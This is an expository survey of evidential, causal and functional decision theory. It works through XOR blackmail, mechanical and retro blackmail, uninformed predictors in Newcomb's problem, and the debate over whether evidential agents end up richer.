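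This is easy to overlook because $900 is small beside $100,000. The lecture notes *XOR Blackmail* (Melas Kyriazi, 2023) use termite damage that costs 100 and a demand of 10, again with a 10% chance of termites. Refusers then expect to lose 10 and payers 19, so being willing to pay nearly doubles the expected loss. Yet someone who already holds the letter loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses.

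### Paying with the letter in hand

MIRI's correspondent thought both comparisons were right, so that never paying is the best strategy at the start, but paying is the best strategy for someone who is going to get a letter. If the predictor is perfect and the woman pays, it would be a contradiction for her to have termites. It therefore seemed to the correspondent that she can in some sense affect whether she has termites now.

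An evidential theorist can defend the payment without going that far. The woman is choosing for herself now that she has a letter, not for all homeowners or for herself last week. Among people who have letters, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. To predict how things will turn out for her, she should look at the people in her own situation.

Soares replies that paying just wastes $1,000, whatever she has learned. He lists four possible worlds, with and without termites and with and without a letter. If she would refuse, the only worlds consistent with a perfect prediction are the one with both termites and a letter and the one with neither. If she would pay, the consistent worlds are the one with a letter but no termites and the one with termites but no letter. Her decision determines which pair is possible, but not whether the house has termites. Paying the $1,000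 only makes letters arrive when the house is sound instead of when it is infested. Soares and Levinstein also argue that this change in when the letter is sent is no real improvement.

This reply explains the evidential theorist's figures. Payers with letters have sound houses because the sender writes to payers only when their houses are sound. Comparing them with refusers who have letters is like comparing two doctors' patients when one doctor admits only the well and the other only the sick. The evidential theorist knows this. She would say that she is using the selection to work out which group she is in, and that the inference is good, but she can't say that her payment made the house any sounder.

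Soares also wants the woman to keep comparing the two pairs of worlds after the letter arrives, without treating the letter as evidence. He suggests that she treat it as an open question whether her situation is contradictory. If she has no termites and is someone who refuses, no letter could have reached her, so by refusing she rules out the scenario in which she gets the letter without having termites. This part of the reply belongs to functional decision theory, and a causal theorist doesn't need it. A causal theorist can reject paying because the woman either has termites or doesn't, and paying costs her $1,000 in both cases.

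Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between CDT and FDT with a woman who has termites and has refused to pay. Asked what would have happened if she had paid, a CDT agent would say that she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost another $1,000. This implies that a perfect predictor would have been wrong. An FDT agent would say that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter. Both agents refuse to pay, so one can reject EDT's advice to pay without deciding which answer is better.

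One can also reject it and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the woman bound herself in advance to take one box, she would very probably get the million, whereas binding herself to pay for letters would bring her more letters without changing her chance of having termites. The prediction determines whether she gets the million in Newcomb's problem, but only whether she gets a letter in XOR blackmail. EDT treats the two correlations alike because each makes an act evidence of a good outcome.

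It doesn't always treat them alike, though. Before a letter comes, the EDT agent would rather be someone who refuses, and would give up to $900 for a device that stopped her from paying. Once the letter comes, she would give far more to get rid of the device. The hitchhiker had the opposite conflict. An evidential theorist may answer that the woman knew less before the letter arrived, and that people often revise their plans when they learn more. But she could foresee exactly what she would learn from a letter and how she would respond, and she still thought that she would be responding badly.

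As in Optional Newcomb, EDT can recommend avoiding free information. Suppose an inspector offers to look at the house before she decides. If she lets him in, she will refuse to pay whatever he finds. At 90% accuracy, the chance of termites is 50% if she refuses, compared with 1.2% if she sends him away and pays. If his visit could not reduce the damage, EDT would recommend sending him away. This looks much like the ostrich-like behavior Lewis complained of.

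Isaacs and Levinstein agree that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but they think their own case of the captive and the colored light supports it better, partly because it needs no exotic predictor. XOR blackmail, however, avoids that case's difficulty about memory loss. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that some readers will feel tempted to pay.

### An income from true letters

A sender who knows that someone follows EDT can check that her house is sound, write to her, and collect $1,000. In a town of 1,000 EDT agents with termites in a tenth of the houses, the sender would earn $900,000. Every letter would be true because, as EY points out, the agents pay.

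CDT and FDT agents benefit from the same sender. They never pay, so a letter to one of them is true only if her house has termites. The letter therefore gives her a free and reliable warning. The sender gains nothing by writing it, except perhaps some credibility with EDT agents.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT agents are systematically exploitable, because anyone who can deliberately tie an agent's acts to bad news can make her pay to avoid the news. If the predictor is perfect, refusing to pay would prove that there are termites, however unlikely they were before, so the sender could demand almost the whole $1,000,000 even if the rumor had only a one-in-a-million chance of being true. This is why the AI system paid $100 million over a risk worth $600,000.

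A sender who sometimes errs can extort much less. Suppose the sender's accuracy is 99% and the rumor has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. If the agent refuses, the sender has almost certainly misjudged her, and the probability that she has termites is only about one in 10,000. She would therefore pay no more than $99. To earn much, a fallible sender has to choose rumors that were already plausible.

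The complaint that EDT is exploitable is more serious than the complaint about a single bad payment, because it doesn't depend on an intuition about what to do with the letter. Before any letter arrives, the EDT agent herself expects to lose money to the sender and get nothing for it. She receives the letter because she is willing to pay once she has it, so it is no defense to say that paying is right for somebody who already has a letter. Still, the sender must know both the state of her house and what she will do. An agent who doubted that any sender knew this much would have less reason to pay and could expect fewer letters.

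### When paying stops the harm

Soares and Fallenstein's other example, *counterfactual blackmail*, is a real threat. A researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and the AI system at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus activates after a day unless the system sends the researcher $100 million before then. The researcher will deploy the virus only if quite sure that the system will pay.

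Yudkowsky and Soares's later version, *mechanical blackmail*, simplifies this. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects to get the money.

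When the agent receives notice that the program is running, she can pay and lose $1,000 or refuse and lose $1,000,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend paying. Neither act would give her evidence about the past, because she already knows that the program is running and why. The two theories therefore assign the same probabilities to everything she can't influence. They disagree in the termite case because paying there doesn't remove the termites, whereas paying here stops the program.

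Before the threat, however, an agent who would refuse is better off, just as with the letter. The perfect blackmailer leaves her alone, while an agent who would pay loses $1,000. Refusers would still do better if the blackmailer wrongly expected payment from 0.09% of them, since they would lose $900 on average rather than $1,000. At an error rate of 0.1%, the two dispositions would cost the same. Evidential and causal theorists would both buy a sufficiently inexpensive device in advance to prevent themselves from paying, and the blackmailer would then have no reason to start the program. FDT recommends refusing even without the device, as theories that evaluate whole policies generally do.

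An agent's decision to protect itself in advance can also be correlated with a prediction of that decision. In *retro blackmail*, a third example from Soares and Fallenstein, the researcher already has a copy of the system's original code. The system can then modify itself to refuse all such demands before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher works out from the old code whether it will do so. A system that follows CDT reasons that nothing it does now can affect what the researcher reads in the old code. If it expects the researcher to have predicted that it would stay as it is and pay, it will even give up to $49 million to avoid the modification, since paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

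Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT suffers from a similar instability. In this example, though, EDT gives the better advice if the system chooses before it knows whether the virus has been deployed. Modifying itself would be strong evidence that the virus had not been deployed, because the researcher would have foreseen the change and kept the virus back. Treating an act as evidence in this way saves the system $100 million here, but costs it the same amount when it answers the message about the scandal.

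Some people defend paying a blackmailer who can really do harm. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz does so in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible at predicting who will pay, so even a person who would refuse might face the demand. The victim is also certain that nothing like this will happen to her again, so refusing would not deter future threats. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, because she already faces the threat, even if she might have avoided it by being a different kind of person.

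He admits that this is not much of an objection to people who would refuse, because neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts. Among people who face the demand, those who pay do far better, but those who would refuse may do better over a whole life because they face fewer demands. Schwarz suggests that a designer who wants blackmailers to leave an agent alone could change what the agent cares about instead of how it decides. An agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit, so refusing has the higher utility for it under both CDT and EDT.

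Schwarz's argument is about threats that payment would stop, so an evidential theorist can't use it to defend paying in XOR blackmail. Schwarz argues that the agent should set aside whatever she can no longer change and consider what her money will do. In mechanical blackmail, paying $1,000 prevents a loss of $1,000,000. But she can no longer change the termite infestation in XOR blackmail, so the same reasoning favors keeping her money.

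## When the predictor knows nothing about the agent's disposition

An *uninformed predictor* knows nothing about the agent's disposition. The being in Newcomb's problem could be a fraud who predicts by tossing a coin, and the sender of the termite letter may never have heard of her. EDT recommends leaving $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, and paying $1,000 in response to the letter, if the agent thinks that somebody has foreseen her choice. If she believes that the prediction is independent of her choice, EDT recommends taking both boxes and ignoring the letter. When she should believe this is easy to misjudge, because an uninformed predictor can have an excellent record. Her choice can also be evidence about a prediction even if the predictor knows nothing about her.

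### When the prediction is independent of the act

If the prediction is independent of her act, the second box is equally likely to be full whether she supposes that she takes one box or both. The prediction difference is then zero, and EDT's calculation is the same as CDT's. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whether the being tossed a coin, always filled the second box or never filled it.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, points out that EDT will recommend taking one box if the difference is even slightly above zero and the prize in the second box is large enough. If the difference is exactly zero, EDT won't recommend taking one box, however large the prize is.

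A sender who knows nothing about the woman with the termite rumor is as likely to expect payment from her if she would pay as if she would refuse. In the earlier notation, a + b = 1, so termites are equally probable either way and EDT tells her to keep her money. The letter itself may still tell her a lot. If one house in ten has termites, her probability of having them once she has the letter depends on how the sender guesses:

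- A sender who tosses a coin writes to half the owners of sound houses and half the owners of infested ones, so her probability stays at 10%.
- A sender who expects everyone to pay writes only to the owners of sound houses, so it falls to zero.
- A sender who expects everyone to refuse writes only to the owners of infested houses, so it rises to 100%.

Her own payment adds nothing to this evidence, so it would just cost her $1,000.

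### A good record without any correlation

Descriptions of Newcomb's problem usually include how often the predictor has been right. Yudkowsky and Soares use a figure of 99%. According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), there is no consensus about the figure, and Arif Ahmed supposes only 90% while calling the predictor highly accurate. These figures are *hit rates*, the share of all predictions that come true. EDT's recommendation depends on the prediction difference, which a hit rate doesn't determine.

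Suppose 90% of the people who face the boxes take one. A lazy predictor who guesses "one box" for everybody will be right 90% of the time. Compare two others:

| Predictor | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Hit rate | Prediction difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses "one box" | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| Guesses "one box" at random, nine times in ten | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0 |
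| Studies each person, with modest success | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.2 |

Someone who knows she faces the lazy predictor is certain that the million is there. She gets $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,001,000 if she takes both, so EDT recommends taking both. The predictor in the last row has the worst record of the three, but it is the only one against which EDT recommends taking only one box.

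A hit rate does determine the difference if half the people who face the boxes take one and half take both. The hit rate is then the average of the two accuracies p and q, so the difference, p + q − 1, is twice the hit rate minus one. A hit rate of 90% gives a difference of 0.8. Nozick thought that people do divide almost evenly, in which case always guessing the same way would be right only about half the time. But of the 126 readers who wrote to Gardner in favor of one box or two, 89 favored one, so guessing "one box" for all of them would have been right about 71% of the time.

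When more people make one choice than the other, a predictor's record shows that it can tell people apart only if its hit rate h exceeds the majority's share m. Among predictors with a given h above m, the least informative is right about everyone in the majority, and its prediction difference is (h − m)/(1 − m). If 90% of people take one box, a record of exactly 90% guarantees no difference, any record above 90.01% guarantees more than the 0.001 that EDT requires, and a record of 95% guarantees at least 0.5.

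Even a real difference among people in general may not apply to the agent herself. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes someone who hears that the predictor is 90% accurate but reasons that its success with other people is irrelevant to her, because she has an unusual characteristic shared by less than 10% of the population. She may be right. But if the difference is 0.8 for ordinary people and zero for people like her, and she is 99% confident that she is an exception, the difference in her own beliefs is still 0.008, eight times the threshold. Under EDT, she should take both boxes only if she is more than 99.875% confident that she is an exception.

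### Doubts about what the predictor knows

The same reasoning applies to an agent who doubts that the predictor has any special ability. Let λ be her probability that it is perfect, and suppose that otherwise it tosses a fair coin. If she takes one box, the probability that it predicted one-boxing is λ + (1 − λ)/2. If she takes both, it is (1 − λ)/2, because only the coin can produce a wrong prediction. The two probabilities differ by λ, so EDT recommends taking one box when λ is greater than 0.1%.

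An agent who is 99.8% sure that she is dealing with a coin-tosser should therefore still take one box. That choice is worth 0.501 × $1,000,000 = $501,000 to her, while taking both is worth 0.499 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $500,000. She is treating a one-in-500 chance that her act reveals the contents of the box as she would treat any other small chance of a large prize, though this may seem credulous. A causal theorist objects to counting this kind of evidence at all, and so would object just as much if λ were 100%.

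Her λ can also represent a predictor she knows to be imperfect. If a predictor is right about 75% of one-boxers and 75% of two-boxers, her conditional probabilities are the same as if she gave equal probability to a perfect predictor and one that flips a fair coin. EDT therefore recommends the same choice in both cases.

Watching the predictor could raise λ quickly. Suppose she starts with λ at one in a million and then sees it make ten correct predictions in a row. A perfect predictor would certainly do this and a coin-tosser would have a 1 in 1,024 chance, so her λ rises to about 0.00102, just enough for EDT to recommend one box. But if all ten people took one box, the lazy predictor would have done equally well. She would learn much more by watching the predictor with a group in which some people take one box and others take two.

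An agent who receives a letter about termites must be a little more confident in the sender's predictions before EDT recommends paying. If one house in ten has termites, EDT recommends paying $1,000 when she assigns a probability of more than about 0.28% to the sender predicting perfectly rather than by tossing a coin.

Somebody might reasonably say she has no idea what λ is. EDT needs a value for it, but other approaches do not. One of them is infra-Bayesianism, the basis of the learning programs described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). It allows for "Knightian" uncertainty, in which an agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities to some hypotheses, and it evaluates each option by its expected value under the least favorable of them. If the only hypotheses are a perfect predictor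 and a coin-tosser, the worst case is $500,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the rule favors one-boxing. If she also includes a predictor who expects everyone to take both boxes, the worst case for one-boxing falls to zero and the rule favors two-boxing. She no longer has to assign a probability to each kind of predictor, but the advice now depends on which kinds she takes seriously.

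### A predictor who knows only what most people do

Suppose the predictor has seen a survey of people like the agent, and predicts that everyone will do what most of them do. It knows nothing about her in particular. She hasn't seen the survey, and she thinks it equally likely that 90% of these people take one box and that only 10% do.

If she regards herself as a typical member of the group, her own choice is evidence about the majority. The probability that most people take one box, given that she does, is 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. Given that she takes both, it is 0.1. The prediction follows the majority, so the prediction difference is 0.8:

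- V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore recommends one box, even though the predictor knows nothing about her disposition. The correlation arises because her choice and the prediction are both evidence of the same fact about other people. If she reads the survey before choosing, she knows what the predictor guessed, so her choice gives her no more evidence about it. EDT then recommends both boxes, which pay $1,001,000 if most people take one box and $1,000 if most people take both.

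She doesn't need to know the exact figure, only which choice is more common. Suppose she starts out regarding every share of one-boxers, from none to all, as equally likely. Her choice then gives a prediction difference of 0.5. If she learns that 90 out of 100 people took one box, she is practically certain that one-boxers are the majority, and the difference is far below the threshold. If the 100 people split evenly, the difference is still about 0.08. With an even split, she would need to know the choices of roughly 640,000 people before the difference fell below the threshold and EDT stopped recommending one box.

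The sender of a termite letter could profit from this kind of ignorance. Suppose the sender knows only whether most homeowners pay, and the woman is unsure whether 90% or 10% of them do. Her paying would be evidence that the sender expected payment, just as if the sender were 90% accurate about her in particular. With a one-in-ten chance of termites, she would pay up to about $488,000 in reply to a form letter. If she then read in a newspaper that most homeowners pay, she would know that the sender writes only to owners whose houses have no termites, and she would have no reason to pay.

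These calculations assume that her choice is typical, but Price's argument about chocolate gives her a reason to doubt this. If she takes one box because she has worked through EDT's reasoning, her choice is evidence mainly about other people who would reason the same way. If they make up a small part of the survey, they may not affect which choice has the majority. EDT can therefore recommend both boxes even to someone who hasn't seen the survey, provided that she thinks she is unusual enough. Lewis's prisoners also have to judge how far one person's choice is evidence of another's, but here the agent has to judge this for a whole population.

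### Predictors who use a trait the agent knows about

A predictor can also sort people by some visible trait. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, Wells describes a case called Bluecomb, in which a highly reliable observer looked at the agent yesterday and put the million in the opaque box if she seemed to have blue eyes. The observer made no prediction about her choice. Wells also supposes that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take two.

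Suppose half of all people have blue eyes, 80% of them take one box, and 20% of everyone else does. The observer is right about eye color 99% of the time. A stranger who hears only that somebody took one box should be 79.4% confident that this person found the million, compared with 20.6% for somebody who took both. The difference is 58.8 percentage points, so if the agent used the stranger's probabilities, she should take one box according to EDT.

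But the agent knows the color of her own eyes. If they are blue, the box is full with probability 0.99 whatever she does, so the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $991,000 for taking both. If they are green, the expected values are $10,000 and $11,000. Given her eye color, her choice is no further evidence about the contents of the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Wells notes this and considers the recommendation correct.

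The example also suggests a reply to Vassend's complaint that EDT needs causal reasoning to decide which facts to hold fixed. The agent doesn't have to identify eye color as a common cause, because she knows her eye color and her probabilities are all already conditional on it. This reply applies only to traits she knows about. Wells also imagines a predictor who scans each agent's brain for a neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. The predictor uses the scan in the same way as eye color, but the agent can't tell whether she has E. Taking one box is evidence that she does, so EDT recommends it if the correlation is strong enough. If she saw the scan result, EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

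William MacAskill uses nationality in the same way in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his example, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only which of the two an agent is. Functional decision theory (FDT) counts a correlation only if the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. This predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so MacAskill expects FDT to recommend taking both boxes. He thinks this undermines the theory, because the appeal of taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. He adds that a predictor only has to be better than chance to create a Newcomb problem.

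For EDT, that last claim needs a qualification. The predictor has to do better than chance among people who share everything the agent knows about herself. Suppose 80% of Scots take one box and 80% of the English take both. A predictor who goes by nationality is right 80% of the time but doesn't meet this condition. A Scot who knows all this is certain that her box is full. Taking both pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000, so EDT and CDT don't conflict for her. An English agent is equally certain that hers is empty.

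An agent may know her nationality but not the national habits. If she knows that 80% of one nation takes one box and 80% of the other takes both, but not which nation is which, then a Scot who takes one box is 80% confident that Scots are the one-boxers. The prediction difference is 0.6, and her expected value is $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. EDT recommends taking both boxes only if she knows her trait and how the predictor uses it.

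*FDT fails to get the answer Y&S want in most instances*, a reply to MacAskill, questions whether anyone should take one box against such a weak method of prediction. It also suggests that nationality might be linked to an agent's reasoning. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is part of the reason one of them takes both boxes. Had she taken one box, the other readers might have done so too, but they may be too few to change the prediction, depending on what other Scots do. If people who never read the tale and take one box make up 54% of all Scots, one-boxers are the majority whatever the readers do. If they make up 45%, one-boxers are the majority only if the readers take one box too.

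The reply is about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, as FDT requires. Under EDT, her choice matters as evidence about the other readers, but it provides no such evidence if she already knows how Scots choose. Someone who has read the statistics could therefore have a reason to take one box under FDT but not under EDT, which reverses the usual view that more correlations matter under EDT.

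MacAskill mentions two other methods of prediction. The predictor might know how the agent has behaved in the past. If she also remembers her past behavior and knows what the predictor infers from it, her next choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Or the predictor might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favorite color and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. She can then infer from the paint that it predicted she would take both boxes. The opaque box is almost certainly empty, so EDT recommends taking the thousand as well.

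He also objects that FDT requires a sharp line between a prediction and a mere regularity. He describes a physical process that inclines some people to take one box and also puts money in the box for them. In a second version, another agent observes the process and puts the money there. It seems arbitrary to him that this extra step should change what one ought to do. EDT avoids the problem because it uses only the probabilities, which can be the same in both versions. Its recommendation does switch when the prediction difference passes 0.001, but taking one box and taking two have the same expected value at that point, so near it her choice makes little difference to her expected payoff.

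### When the agent ignores what she knows about herself

Sjölander's analysis shows that much depends on letting the agent use this knowledge. In his model, the predictor goes by facts such as age, sex and education. It may also use signs such as eye movements, body language or neural activity, which a person's decision theory could affect. He imagines a policy-maker who could teach everybody the same theory. If the predictor uses only facts like age, the teaching would not change any predictions or which boxes are full, so everyone who learned to take one box would lose $1,000.

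Sjölander finds that CDT does better than EDT in this situation. But his version of EDT compares the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers in the whole population, and he assumes that agents estimate these correctly. Younger people might take one box more often, for example, and the predictor might fill more boxes for them. One-boxers would then win more on average, and an agent who used the population's averages would take one box whatever her age. This is the "naive" EDT of the smoking debate. In Jeffrey's theory, she uses her probabilities given everything she knows. If she knows her age, sex and education, and how the predictor uses them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so she takes both boxes. Sjölander's result is a good reason not to decide by population averages, but it doesn't count against EDT for an agent who knows what the predictor knows.

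It is harder to say what follows if the predictor knows only that the agent follows EDT and what she believes. Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor follows their EDT agent's reasoning and so foresees that she will take one box. She knows her theory and beliefs as well as the predictor does, but before she finishes deliberating, she may not know what EDT will recommend. Taking one box would then be evidence that EDT recommends it, and therefore that the predictor reached the same conclusion. At that stage she is like someone who hasn't read the survey. Once she has worked out the answer, her act gives her no more information about it, as if she had read the survey.

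If the agent acts while she is still unsure what the predictor concluded, she may take one box and find a million in it. If she keeps reflecting until she is certain, EDT recommends taking both boxes, and a predictor who followed her reasoning that far will have left out the million. Whether her choice and the prediction are correlated then depends on when deliberation ends, which Skyrms and Huttegger disagree about. Knowing what information a predictor has is therefore not always enough to tell whether EDT will recommend taking one box.

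### Which recommendations change

The table compares EDT's recommendations in five problems. The column for uninformed predictors assumes the agent believes the prediction is independent of her act, so it leaves out cases in which she is unsure what most people do. The other column assumes a prediction difference well above the threshold. Both columns assume she cares only about her life and her money.

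An uninformed driver rescues travelers regardless of whether they would pay, perhaps by stopping for all of them. An uninformed blackmailer starts the program without first working out whether the victim will give in. EDT's advice in these two problems is the same as when the predictor is informed. But the predictor's ignorance does change whether it would have been better to be disposed to act otherwise, which matters to theories that evaluate policies. EDT's advice depends on the act being evidence of the prediction only in Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail.

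| Problem | Informed predictor | Uninformed predictor | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Take both boxes | Whether her act is evidence that the second box is full |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | She can see the million |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | She knows that she is safe |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | Pay | Refuse to pay | Whether paying is evidence that she has no termites |
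| Mechanical blackmail, program running | Pay | Pay | Paying stops the program |

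## Whether evidential agents end up richer, 2008 to 2024

If the being in Newcomb's problem really can foresee choices, most people who take one box leave with a million dollars, and most people who take both leave with a thousand. Many defenders of EDT think this is a strong argument for their theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, repeats a version by Ahmed and Price, which runs roughly as follows:

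1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Lewis had named the argument after a taunt one-boxers liked to use, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" According to Wells, Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could use the taunt against one-boxers and decided there was none. In such a case, an evidential theorist would have to be certain that somebody had richly rewarded, in advance, a choice she considers irrational. But then making that choice would be excellent news, so EDT would recommend it. Since 2008 several philosophers have tried to turn the argument against EDT in other ways.

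### Better choices or better boxes

Causal theorists reply that the two groups were offered different amounts of money. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that two-boxers do better than one-boxers in rooms with only $1,000 and in rooms with $1,001,000, and that one-boxers are richer overall because they tend to walk into rooms with more money. Wells compares one-boxers to the blue-eyed people in his other example, who also find a million dollars waiting for them, but whose wealth is no reason to think that leaving $1,000 behind is a good idea.

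Wells also points out that the argument assumes EDT is correct if it defines the rational act as the one with the highest average return, because an act's average return is its value under EDT. He therefore restates it as an inference to the best explanation. The argument is then that EDT's followers end up richer in Newcomb's problem because EDT gives them better advice. Causal theorists instead explain the difference in wealth by saying that the predictor favored EDT's followers.

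Wealth can still be a sign of rationality when everyone has the same chances. In an example from Wells, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. People can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average and those who pay lose $2,000, and only their choices explain the difference. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has a two-boxer defend a related idea, that rationality shows in the wealth people create in the long run rather than the wealth they end up with. By that measure, a one-boxer who leaves with a million hasn't created that wealth, because it was already in the box.

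Causal theorists often reply that two-boxers who made a thousand never had the opportunity to make more. Ahmed's *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that some philosophers can't consistently give this reply because of their views on Frankfurt cases, which come from the debate about free will. In these cases, somebody stands ready to make an agent act in a certain way but never has to interfere, because the agent acts that way on his own. Ahmed argues that anyone who thinks this agent lacks opportunities, in the way these philosophers typically claim, must give up the opportunity defense of two-boxing. But not all causal theorists hold that view of Frankfurt cases, and they can make their point without the word "opportunity", since the contents of one-boxers' and two-boxers' boxes differed before anyone chose.

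### Bets on a baseball game

Arntzenius tried to describe a case in which EDT's followers do worse and nobody has rigged the boxes. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game the agent must make one of two bets, with payoffs that Wells sets out:

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
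| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

A perfect predictor of the bettor's choices and of the games tells her beforehand whether she will win or lose her bet. If she hears that she will win, a bet on the Yankees brings $1 and a bet on the Red Sox brings $2. If she hears that she will lose, the Yankees cost her $2 and the Red Sox $1. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox every time, and it seems an agent who follows it will lose 70 cents a game. According to Arntzenius, CDT recommends the Yankees every time, because the message by itself doesn't make a Yankees win any less likely. A CDT agent would then gain 70 cents a game.

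Ahmed and Price objected that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's account of when a belief in backward causation makes sense. They also objected that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells explains this second objection by separating the agent's point of view before the message from the one after it. Before the message, the agent expects the Yankees to be the better bet, and EDT doesn't recommend the Red Sox. After it, EDT recommends the Red Sox, and among people who have heard the same message, those who bet on the Red Sox do $1 better. The loss of 70 cents appears only if one combines EDT's advice from after the message with the average from before it.

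Both comparisons can be correct. If 1,000 people bet on each team, 900 of the Yankees bettors hear that they will win, but only 100 of the Red Sox bettors do. Red Sox bettors do $1 better than Yankees bettors who hear the same thing, but they do worse overall because most of them hear that they will lose.

The causal theorist's reply about Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers whether the opaque box is full or empty, but they get less on average because most of them have an empty box. An evidential theorist can accept the earlier reply and reject this one only because the bettor has heard her message, while the person choosing boxes hasn't seen inside. The evidential theorist groups people by what they know, whereas the causal theorist groups them by facts they can't influence, such as whether the box is full.

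Arntzenius's claim about CDT holds only if the agent has no beliefs about which bet she will make. If she hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, she should expect the Yankees to lose, so CDT recommends the Red Sox. If she instead expects to bet on the Red Sox, CDT recommends the Yankees. Wells shows that if agents can pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series, followers of both theories will pay it, bet on the Yankees and end up equally rich.

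### A coin toss with a light

Wells wanted a problem in which everyone has the same chances and EDT's followers still do worse, so he added a predictor to his coin toss. The coin first determines whether the box holds the $6,000 check or the $4,000 bill. The predictor then forecasts whether the agent will take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, and sets a light accordingly:

| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: buys it |
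|---|---|---|
| Box holds the check | Light on | On or off at random |
| Box holds the bill | On or off at random | Light off |

The agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to see it. She then either takes the box or buys it. Buying something she could have for free seems absurd, and before she sees the light, EDT also recommends taking it. The check is equally likely to be there either way, so taking the box is worth $1,000 and buying it is worth −$2,000.

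EDT's advice changes once she has looked. Suppose for simplicity that the predictor never makes a mistake, and that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor foresaw it, and in that column the light is on only when the check is there. If she takes it for free, the check is there with probability 2/3. So:

- V(buy) = $3,000
- V(take) = 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667

If the light is off, the check is there with probability 1/3 if she buys the box, and certainly absent if she takes it:

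- V(buy) = 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667
- V(take) = −$4,000

EDT therefore recommends buying regardless of what the light shows. An agent who foresees this will pay the $2,000 to avoid wasting $3,000 later. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free in either case, and gains $1,000 on average. The EDT agent ends up with exactly $2,000 less than the CDT agent, however the coin lands.

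This happens only if the predictor is very accurate. At 99% accuracy, EDT still favors buying by about $220. Below about 97%, EDT would recommend taking the box for free even after she had looked, so she would have no reason to pay.

When an EDT agent can look inside the box in Newcomb's problem, she also pays to avoid the information, but she still ends up richer than a CDT agent. Wells thinks his new case is different because a fair coin determines what is in the box before the predictor does anything. He argues that the best explanation of the difference in wealth in his case is that CDT recommends better choices.

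An evidential theorist might blame the EDT agent's loss on her inability to commit herself in advance. If she could look at the light and commit herself to taking the box for free, she would do just as well as the CDT agent. Wells answers that CDT agents can't commit themselves either, so this inability can't explain why only EDT agents lose money. He adds that EDT would recommend that the agent make herself follow CDT for the rest of the problem if she could, even though she expects to keep all her values and information.

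In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replied that Wells had not described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. As Weatherson summarizes the reply, comparing the two agents is unfair because they have different evidence about what will happen next. One knows at the first stage that she will follow EDT at the second, and the other knows that she will follow CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT, also think that the two agents don't face the same problem. Ahmed goes further and argues that Wells's example yields four possible problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well in every one. He also presents another case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up worse off.

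The reply is right about the fee, because a CDT agent who expected to follow EDT at the second stage would also pay the $2,000. The theories therefore disagree only after the agent has seen the light, and the figures then resemble those for the baseball bets. Of 400 people who buy the box, 100 see the light on and gain $3,000 each, and 300 see it off and lose $3,667 on average. Of 400 who take it for free, 300 see it on and gain $2,667 on average, and 100 see it off and lose $4,000 each. Buyers do better on average than others who have seen the same light, but overall they end up with an average of $3,000 less than people who take the box for free.

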